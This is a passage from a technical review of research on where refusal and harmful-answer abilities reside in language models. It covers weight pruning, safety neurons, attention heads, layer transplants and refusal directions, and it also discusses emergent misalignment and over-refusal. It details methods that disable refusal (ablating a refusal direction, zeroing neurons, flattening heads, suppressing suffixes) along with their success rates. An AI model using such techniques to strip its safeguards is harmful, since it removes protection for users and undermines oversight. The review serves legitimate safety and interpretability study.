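Removing the harmful-answer weights impairs the model's ability to write harmful answers but leaves refusal intact, while removing the refusal weights has the opposite effect. This double dissociation is unusual because refusing a request and carrying it out are competing responses, so a single mechanism that shifts the model between them could produce the same pattern. The best evidence against a single mechanism comes from the hardest test, in which harmfulness fell even though the team had already disabled refusal.

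The low overlap between the refusal weights and the harmful-answer weights adds little evidence that the two abilities depend on different weights. All pairs of sets for the four abilities had a Jaccard index below 0.033. But the refusal weights in the table came from the opposite end of the same signed ranking as the harmful-answer weights, so those two sets could hardly have overlapped.

The models could still recognize and explain harm after the harmful-answer weights were removed, but only prefilling revealed this. Without it, the pruned Llama refused every request to explain why something was harmful, and the pruned Qwen refused 91% of simple yes-or-no questions about harm. Orgad and colleagues compare refusal to a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. Llama's ability to recognize harm was not fully intact, however, because it called 32% of harmless requests harmful after pruning.

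Removing refusal also damaged explanations. After the team pruned the 14B Qwen using the method of Wei and colleagues, the model explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. Writing harmful answers is therefore more clearly separate from understanding harm than understanding harm is from refusing. However, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes different directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations.

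The knowledge needed for harmful answers also remains after pruning. Fine-tuning the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmfulness scores, and 30 examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and violence from scratch. But the answers were often less useful than their scores suggested. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the unpruned Llama gave a full specification, which StrongREJECT scored 0.95, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description, which scored 0.81. A second judge, which rated how much each reply would help a malicious user, gave the pruned models lower marks overall.

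### Why 0.001% and 3% are not comparable

Wei and colleagues removed up to 3% of a model's weights to abolish refusal, while Orgad and colleagues removed 0.001% to suppress harmful answers. Comparing these figures is misleading because the two teams studied different models, scored weights differently and chose their cut-offs by different criteria. When Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from their own models, the method of Wei and colleagues removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the signed score did, for a similar change in behaviour. That factor is nearly as large as the 3,000-fold gap between the two teams' figures, so the choice of method could account for most of the gap.

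The two sets of refusal weights overlapped by only 0.02% in Llama, so neither can be the only set on which refusal depends. There may likewise be several sets whose removal impairs harmful answers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, when they edited weights to stop models from lying on instruction. They selected the weights by two different rules, and the two selections barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.04. Both edits still made the models more honest, raising the share of honest answers from 63.0% to 76.6% in one case and 84.9% in the other.

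A small set of weights can also be spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues selected weights across the whole model, then removed only those within a run of consecutive layers. For refusal, removing the selected weights in five to seven layers, or 11–16% of the model, had the same effect as removing the full set. For harmful answers, no run of up to half the layers was enough in either Qwen model. In Llama, half the layers were enough, but no run of eight layers within that half lowered the score below 0.61, compared with 0.67 for the intact model.

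Producing harmful answers therefore seems to depend on a small number of weights spread over many layers. The contrast with refusal is less certain, because the refusal search used the much larger set chosen by Wei and colleagues' method. Even a sixth of that set probably contains hundreds of times as many weights as the whole harmful-answer set. A fair comparison would use sets of similar size to search for both behaviours.

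### When does the separation appear in training?

Orgad and colleagues repeated their experiment on six checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which, unlike most models, has public checkpoints from each stage of training. Three of these stages come after pretraining on text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers that it generates.

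The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering the TriviaQA score by no more than ten points. The refusal rates come from the prefilling test and include replies that only add a warning.

| Checkpoint | Reduction with prefilling (%) | Reduction with prefilling and refusal removed (%) | Refusal rate before and after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1 | – | 33, 8 |
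| Mid-training | 54.7 | – | 45, 13 |
| Long-context training | 77.6 | – | 50, 50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 | 46, 96 |
| DPO | 98.0 | 94.1 | 79, 99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 | 87, 98 |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning works mainly by making the model refuse, and most of the benefit disappears when refusal is removed. From DPO onwards, pruning also impairs the model's ability to write harmful answers. A ten-point loss is large for models that start at 33–45% on TriviaQA, but the jump at DPO remains with a five-point limit. With refusal removed, the reductions are then 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% at the following stage.

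Other models mostly fit this account. With refusal removed and a ten-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 39.7% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developers gave it no explicit safety training. With prefilling alone and a five-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by 47.5% in pretrained Llama and 92.2% in the chat version. Pretrained Qwen fits less well, because pruning reduced its harmfulness by more than 93% in both sizes, nearly as much as in the chat versions. Orgad and colleagues note that pretrained Qwen also refuses some harmful requests, and suspect that its pretraining data contained examples of refusal.

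They conclude that safety training concentrates harmful writing into a smaller and more separable set of weights. The OLMo-3 results are good evidence of when this happens, but they come from a single training run in which the data changed along with the training method, so they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether DPO itself caused the jump. Model size also matters. They could not separate harmful writing from utility in a 1.5B Qwen chat model, and in the 7B version they could do so only with a significant loss of utility.

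### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans.

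Orgad and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment also depends on a small set of weights. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. The copy then answered 1,000 further prompts from the same area, and the team used those answers to score the weights. They removed the top-ranked weights from the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. A judge model then rated the pruned model's replies to eight open-ended questions. A reply counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the area of the training data.

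Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every combination of model and training area. Pruning weights chosen in one area usually reduced it after training in another as well. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice as well as the unpruned ones did, so pruning limited how far the behaviour spread beyond that advice. It sometimes damaged the models' other abilities more than pruning for harmful answers did, and the 14B Qwen lost a good deal of its coding ability after pruning for extreme sports.

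Removing the weights behind harmful answers before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. This reverses a claim in an earlier abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* that the concentration of these weights "explains emergent misalignment". The ability to write malware on request and the tendency to become malicious after training on bad medical advice now look largely separate.

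*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives independent support for a shared component. Removing a small group of directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. With the same number of random directions removed, the misalignment rate was still 27.5%.

The effect may be less robust than these results suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping fine-tuning early usually prevented it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Orgad and colleagues took all three of their datasets from one earlier project, so a style common to those datasets could explain part of the transfer between areas.

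### Pruning unsafe weights as a defence

If removing weights can make a model less able to write harmful text, developers might use pruning as a safety measure. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, using a variant of the Wanda score that compares each weight's activity during unsafe and safe replies. They removed about 3% of each model's weights in steps. Utility in the table is a judge's rating out of 10.

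| Model | Unsafe replies before and after (%) | Over-refusal before and after (%) | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8, 1.17 | 22.7, 46.0 | 8.07, 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2, 4.33 | 17.7, 25.3 | 8.78, 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8, 3.83 | 16.3, 24.3 | 8.90, 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67, 1.00 | 42.5, 65.0 | 7.35, 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety weakened by fine-tuning | 20.2, 3.67 | 43.0, 24.3 | 8.61, 7.13 |

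Unsafe replies fell sharply in every model, but over-refusal doubled in Mistral-7B and rose in all the others except the weakened Llama. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, so much of the improvement comes from refusing more often. Unlike Orgad and colleagues, Si and colleagues did not disable refusal and test again, so their results don't show whether the pruned models could still write the harmful answers. One automated jailbreak, PAIR, still succeeded against the pruned Mistral-7B in 21.8% of attempts, down from 54.0% before pruning.

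## How few neurons, attention heads or layers does refusal depend on?

Wei et al. and Orgad et al. picked individual weights from across the network. Other researchers remove or replace whole components, such as a neuron, an attention head or the MLPs in a run of layers. Their counts differ widely. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports single neurons with a decisive effect on refusal, while the best-known early study put the number of neurons at 20,000.

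### The neurons that safety training changes

That early study is by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then used DPO to make them safer, and looked for the neurons that behaved most differently afterwards. If $a_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$ of a reply, its score is

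$$S_i = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_t\left(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\right)^2}$$

They tested the high-scoring neurons with a form of activation patching rather than by removing them. At every token of a reply, they copied those neurons' activations from the safer model into the less safe one. A separate model then scored each reply, with lower scores for safer text.

According to the study, copying 20,000 neurons was enough to recover over 90% of the safer model's performance. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The 90% figure depends on the model, the test set and how recovery is measured. On the main test set, copying the neurons restored 102% of the improvement from DPO in Llama-2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. Gemma passes 90% only when recovery is calculated as a ratio of raw cost scores, which ignores how safe the model already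 was before DPO. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the share restored was 71–82%. Copying random neurons, with the same number from each layer, had no effect.

The study can't show how much attention contributes to safety after ordinary training, because its training method could change only the scale of MLP activations. The difference between the two models therefore had to lie in the neurons, and copying all of them would have restored all of the safety behaviour. Copying also tests whether neurons can transfer safety to another model, and a component can pass that test even if the model would refuse just as well without it.

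Some of these neurons also affect helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues trained models to be more helpful instead of safer, about 15,000 neurons appeared on both the safety and helpfulness lists. Replacing the safe model's activations in those shared neurons with the helpful model's made the safe model more helpful and less safe.

### The neurons that respond to harmful requests

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) ranked neurons by the difference between each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, a method called *contrastive neuron attribution*. They removed the top 0.1% by setting them to zero, then used a keyword list to count refusals of 100 harmful requests.

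| Chat model | Refusal rate before (%) | Refusal rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 8 |

Refusal fell by 44% and 36% in the two 3B models, although the usual summary is that it falls by more than half. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, stayed within one point on average.

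The keyword list probably exaggerates the effect, at least in Llama. When a judge model rated the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, compliance scores rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models. Apparently, when the Llama models stopped refusing, they often did not give harmful answers. The baseline is also unreliable. The intact Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of requests in one experiment but 43% in another on the same benchmark. Herring and colleagues attribute the gap to using fewer prompts to select the neurons, but that selection cannot affect a model before any neurons are removed. They compared their method with steering the residual stream, but not with removing an equal number of random neurons.

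They ran the same procedure on the base models, which have had no chat training. Removing the selected neurons mostly changed the topic or phrasing of the text. They conclude that chat training turns an existing ability to distinguish harmful requests into a mechanism for refusing them. This is plausible, but most base models refused so rarely that there was little refusal to remove. In Qwen2.5-72B, which refused most often, the refusal rate fell from 35% to 21%. If chat training does reuse an existing structure, it mostly uses different neurons. The base and chat versions shared only 17 of their top 200 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B.

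The selected neurons are mostly near the end of the network. In the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the top 200 were in the last three layers. The same method gave similar figures for a task about capital cities (86.5%) and one about grammar (82.5%), so the late position seems to reflect the method, or transformers in general, more than it reflects refusal.

### Fifty neurons that change the wording

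Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, reduced the number to 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B, or 0.014%, by using a much narrower measure. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Liu and colleagues subtracted the average logit of openings such as "Sure" from that of openings such as "Sorry". A positive difference predicts a refusal.

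They then compared each harmful request with a copy in which the spelling of the key words was scrambled, and scored each neuron by

$$I_n = c_n \cdot \Delta a_n$$

Here $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two versions, and $c_n$ is how strongly the neuron's output pushes the gap up or down. If $c_n$ is 0.5 and the activation falls from 3 to 1, the neuron accounts for a fall of 1 in the gap.

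Removing the 50 top-ranked neurons shrank the gap by 64% on the 16 requests used to select them and by 57% on 200 new requests. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%.

But the model complied with only three of the 520 AdvBench requests that Liu and colleagues tested, and it added disclaimers to all three. The form of its reply changed in 80% of cases, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal and unethical (296 replies). The model kept giving these warnings even with 500 neurons removed. The 50 neurons therefore control how Qwen3-4B words its refusal but have little effect on whether it refuses, as Liu and colleagues also conclude.

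One of their own experiments seems to contradict this, since removing the same 50 neurons "flipped" 12 of 14 refused requests to compliance. However, that test generated only 60 tokens per reply and probably counted many of the warnings as compliance. Defining the gap with an entirely different refusal word produced a set of neurons that overlapped with the first by only 30%, which is further evidence that the neurons deal with wording.

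Other models behaved differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 50 neurons flipped 5 of 12 requests on the short test. Removing 1,000 flipped all 12 but degraded about half of the replies. In two of the three Gemma generations tested, removal had no effect on the gap.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to sycophancy. They put 30 factual questions to Qwen3.5-2B and then challenged its correct answers. The intact model gave in on 36.7% of the questions, and with 20 neurons removed it never gave in. But when users began with a false claim, removing 10 neurons cut the rate at which the model corrected it from 51.5% to zero. Doubling the activation of those neurons raised the rate to 88%.

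Here too, part of the change is in the opening words. When a user suggested that London was the capital of France, the model with 10 neurons removed began by agreeing, then said the capital was Paris. The neurons seem to support second-guessing in general, which helps the model correct users' mistakes but also leads it to doubt its own correct answers. Shapira and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they removed individual weights.

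### Does one attention head control refusal?

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) raised the compliance rate of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.04 to 0.64 by disabling one of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the head separately for each request, picking the one that most changed the model's next-token prediction when disabled. Disabling a single head chosen for a whole dataset had a similar effect, raising the compliance rate by between 0.58 and 0.63. The effect was smaller in Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama-2, where compliance rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

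The effect of disabling a head depends on the method. A head normally gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others and passes on the resulting mixture. Zhou and colleagues succeeded when they flattened these weights, so that the head averaged all earlier tokens equally. They also tried shrinking the head's output almost to zero, which is closer to what ablation usually means. For heads chosen across a whole dataset, shrinking the output changed compliance by at most 0.03, even when they did it to five heads at once.

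Removing the head's output did not weaken refusal, so Llama-2 can refuse without it. The flattened head may instead weaken refusal by sending misleading information to later layers. Zhou and colleagues think that the head extracts important information about the request and that other parts of the model can compensate when its output is removed. Under either explanation, the result does not show that refusal depends on one head. The two procedures' lists of the ten top-ranked heads also hardly overlapped.

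Later attempts to disable refusal by removing a few attention heads have mostly failed. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that zeroing up to 20 supposed safety heads undid at most one refusal in each of three models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes removing whole attention layers, one at a time, from a model with 14 billion weights. Only removing the first layer had much effect. It reduced refusal of 16 harmful requests from 100% to 69%, but also made the text less coherent. Refusal could still depend on a compact mechanism in the MLPs, which that experiment did not change.

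Removing tens of attention heads weakens refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how strongly their output points along the *refusal direction*, the direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests on average. They ranked the heads separately for each request, removed the highest-ranked ones and used a safety classifier to judge the replies. Harmful replies increased substantially in four models, and with 50 heads removed, Llama-3 wrote detailed answers to requests it had refused. With around 200 removed, replies became very short or incoherent. One Qwen model also said it did not understand the request in 4% of replies with 100 heads removed and 46% with 200.

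Huang and colleagues found their heads mainly in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found theirs mainly in early ones. The two rankings may identify heads with different roles. Disrupting an early head can alter everything computed after it, while heads with a high projection on the refusal direction write the refusal signal themselves. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that a small subset of heads contributes most to such directions. However, a head's share of the refusal signal need not match its effect on the model's output.

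*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Weakening only 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%.

### Moving layers from one model to another

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, asked which layers hold the changes made by safety training. They used two pairs of models with the same architecture, where only one model in each pair had received safety training. They copied selected weight matrices from the safety-trained model into the same positions in the other model, then counted how many prompts that model refused. They used only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had originally answered, and they read every reply themselves.

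The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 on each of three prompt sets (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order).

| Weights copied from the safe model | Qwen-based pair | Llama-based pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| MLPs in layers 8–11 | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Best other block of four MLPs | 6, 3, 9 | 1, 0, 0 |

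MLP weights carry more of the refusal behaviour than attention weights. In a larger test on the Qwen-based pair, transplanting MLP weights restored 61 of 100 refusals, compared with 8 for attention weights. However, the MLPs hold about seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen-based models, and about four times as many in the Llama-based ones, so the two transplants were not equal in size. The MLP transplant also caused over-refusal, making the Qwen-based model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

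Layers 8–11 stand out because of a search in which Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that gained the most refusals. This block came first in all six searches, but it led by only one refusal in four of them and tied in the other two, where the researchers broke the tie by counting replies that were safe without being refusals. In the larger test, it restored 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block restored 11.

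Transplanting half the network, including attention, gave different results. In the larger test on the Qwen-based pair, the second half restored 44 refusals, while the first half, which contains layers 8–11, restored only 24. In the Llama-based pair, the first half did better on two prompt sets and equally well on the third. So there is some evidence that layers 8–11 matter more than other blocks of the same size, but no evidence that refusal is located there.

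The blocks also depend on each other. On TwinPrompt, the eight MLP blocks of the Llama-based model restored a total of three refusals when transplanted separately, and 21 when transplanted together. Adding a block can also reduce refusal. In the larger Qwen test, the number of refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. That drop could be chance, since the replies were sampled with some randomness, but similar drops occurred in five of the six original searches.

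Zong and colleagues say their method shows where safety information is stored, not how the model computes refusal. Suppose attention already picks out the dangerous words in a request before safety training, and the training only teaches the MLPs to respond to them. Transplanting the trained attention weights would then add nothing, even though the model could not refuse without attention. A transplanted block can also fail because earlier layers do not supply the input it learned to use.

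Zhou and colleagues had earlier tried roughly the reverse, putting the attention weights of base Llama-2 into the chat model, and it stayed almost as safe as before. But when Liu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, they found that all of the larger weight changes were in attention, not the MLPs. They infer that training works by routing signals through neurons that already existed. However, they measured the size of the changes and not their effect on behaviour, and many small changes to the MLPs could matter more than a few large ones in attention.

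### Why the counts differ so much

A neuron in Llama-2-7B has about 12,000 weights and an attention head has about two million, so component counts are a poor basis for comparison. The table converts the counts into approximate shares of a model's weights.

| Study | Components | Share of weights | Selection rule | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 20,000 neurons | 3.6% (Llama-2-7B) | Activation changes most in safety training | Random neurons, matched by layer | Cost score: 81–102% of the safety gain restored on the main test |
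| Herring and colleagues | 0.1% of neurons | 0.07% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Activation differs most between harmful and harmless prompts | Intact model | Keyword list: refusal falls by 36–98% |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 neurons | 0.01% (Qwen3-4B) | Effect on the first-word gap | Random neurons from the same layers | Full replies: 80% change form, 3 of 520 comply |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 head | 0.03% (Llama-2-7B) | Largest change in the next-token prediction | Intact model | Compliance rises from 0.04 to 0.64 |
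| Zong and colleagues | MLPs in layers 8–11 | 11% (Qwen-based pair) | Most refusals gained in a search | Other blocks of four MLPs | Human reading: 13 of 100 refusals restored |

Restoring a behaviour generally takes more components than disrupting it. Chen and colleagues had to reproduce most of what safety training had done, whereas corrupting one attention head can disrupt a process that involves many other components. So even when removing a few components is enough to disrupt a behaviour, the mechanism behind it may still be spread across much of the network.

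The answer also depends on how refusal is measured. In Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons (0.014% of the total) is enough to change the first words of a reply but has almost no effect on whether the model carries out the request.

The researchers also chose how many neurons to include. Liu and colleagues found that the effect levelled off at about 37 neurons and rounded up to 50. Herring and colleagues chose 0.1% because it worked reliably in models of every size. Chen and colleagues did look for the smallest sufficient set, and stopped at 20,000 neurons because that nearly restored safety. But each team took neurons only from the top of its own ranking, and a different ranking might have produced a smaller set.

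## Is refusal controlled by a single direction in the activations?

A signal in a language model can run along a direction in the residual stream that mixes thousands of coordinates and belongs to no single neuron, head or layer. Researchers look for such directions by comparing a model's activations on contrasting texts, then test them by adding or removing them while the model writes. This approach is called *representation engineering*, and refusal is its central case. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models and found such a direction in each. Removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

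### Removing and adding a direction

The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the residual stream over each group. The difference between the averages is a vector $d$, and dividing it by its length gives a unit vector $r$:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with averages of $(4, 5)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones. Then $d$ is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5, and $r$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the direction from an activation $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $r$:

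$$x' = x - r\,(r\cdot x)$$

For $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 0)$, the product $r \cdot x$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$. Subtracting $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$ from $x$ leaves $x' = (3.2, -2.4)$. Nothing along $r$ remains, because $r \cdot x' = 1.92 - 1.92 = 0$. The second coordinate changed from 0 to −2.4, so removing one direction can change every coordinate.

To induce refusal, the team added $d$ itself, which moves an average harmless activation in the example from $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 5)$. They added $d$ at one layer but removed $r$ at every layer and every token.

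Each layer and each token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply gives a different $d$. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidates that induced refusal when added and barely changed the model's response to harmless requests when removed. Then they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusal on 32 further harmful requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the words that open a refusal. The refusal direction is therefore the candidate with the largest effect on behaviour, which may not be the one that best separates harmful from harmless text.

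### Results in 13 chat models

The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The main test used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset, and the replies were scored with both a phrase list and a safety classifier. The intact models refused nearly all of the requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals, and the classifier found unsafe content in the replies. Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

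A second test used 159 requests from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage that each model carried out.

| Model | Intact | Direction removed, usual system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

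With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B still carried out fewer than 5% of the requests when given its usual system prompt. Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary for refusal, but Llama-2 seems able to refuse without it when the system prompt tells it to be careful. The same system prompt made no significant difference to Qwen. Across 12 varied system prompts, compliance without the direction averaged 30.0% in Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% in Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points).

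Other abilities changed little. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

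Removing or adding a direction can push a model into states that it might never reach by itself, so these results don't show that the model normally uses the direction. Arditi and colleagues therefore examined a suffix that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing. Adding the suffix to harmful requests reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left the activation high. The suffix also shifted attention from the request to itself in the eight attention heads that write most strongly to the direction. This is good evidence that the direction has a role in normal refusals, though it comes from one suffix in one small model.

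### Why one direction does not mean one place

All attention heads and MLPs share the residual stream, so many layers can write to or read from the same direction. Knowing the direction therefore tells us how the signal is represented, but not which components produce it.

The removal experiment cannot settle this either, because it removes the direction from the whole network. Editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream to remove the direction would have the same effect. Wei and colleagues removed ranks in a similar way, but chose different directions for each matrix. Refusal therefore depends on only one of the thousands of dimensions in the activation space, but that dimension is present in every layer.

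A July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B tested how much the choice of layer matters. The most effective single direction came from layer 12, and removing it at all 32 layers gave a compliance rate of 97% on JailbreakBench. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer also gave 97%. Doing this at every layer except 12 gave 98%, so suppressing refusal did not require intervening at layer 12.

These results don't rule out a contribution from layer 12. Each layer only adds to the stream it receives, so neighbouring layers probably have similar directions, and the removal at layer 13 would erase much of what layer 12 had added. All three results were also near 100%, so the test could not detect a small contribution. A score based on the probabilities of the reply's first word, where lower means a weaker tendency to refuse, did differ. It was −3.67 when layer 12's direction was removed everywhere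 and about −1 in the other two conditions.

The replication covers one model and relies on a keyword list to identify refusals. Before any intervention, the list flagged 15 of 100 replies to harmless requests as refusals, but reading the replies revealed no real refusals.

### Cones of refusal directions

Averaging activations finds one direction per layer and position, but other directions might also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for them in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalized any direction whose removal changed replies to harmless requests. The resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as those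 of Arditi and colleagues and reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by 40% on average, so part of that loss came from an imprecise choice of direction.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A *concept cone* contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, and in Gemma-2-2B performance dropped markedly beyond four. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones.

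Refusal could have a single mechanism even if a cone of directions controls it. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction at right angles to the original refusal direction, but removing the new direction also weakened the original one in later layers. Later layers can compute one signal from another, so two directions can belong to the same mechanism even when they are at right angles.

The team therefore set a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Several directions approximately passed, and removing any of them suppressed refusal more than removing a random direction, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last.

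In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together steadily raised compliance, and removing four raised it more than removing the original direction did. Removing several directions of the original kind, taken from different layers, produced no similar gain. This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but it comes from one small model. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced by removing or adding the original direction. They may therefore have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of reply.

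Optimization can also find directions that change behaviour but that no ordinary input affects. Suffixes trained to suppress the first independent direction got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did, so text alone can suppress it.

### Is the direction about harm or about refusing?

A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the average activations of the two groups differ both in what the user asked and in how the model is about to respond. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". To separate the two differences, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* examines cases where the model erred by accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

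At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by content, so a harmful request that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that precede the reply, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse, so the same request lay closer to the harmless requests that the model would answer. Leaving out those markers greatly reduced refusal, which suggests that the model often forms its refusal there.

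The team took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either to a harmless request made the model refuse. To tell the two directions apart, they also asked the model whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

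The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusal words. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, because it is both the correct judgement of a harmless request and a negative word that a refusal direction might promote however the model judges the request. When a reader asked about this, the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly. Repeating the test with the two answer words swapped would help separate these explanations.

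Other results support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged, and *HARC* (2026) also describes the two as separable directions. The weight-removal experiments of Orgad and colleagues are consistent with the distinction in Llama-3.1-8B but less so in the 14B Qwen, which detected harm less reliably without its refusal weights.

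### Refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge

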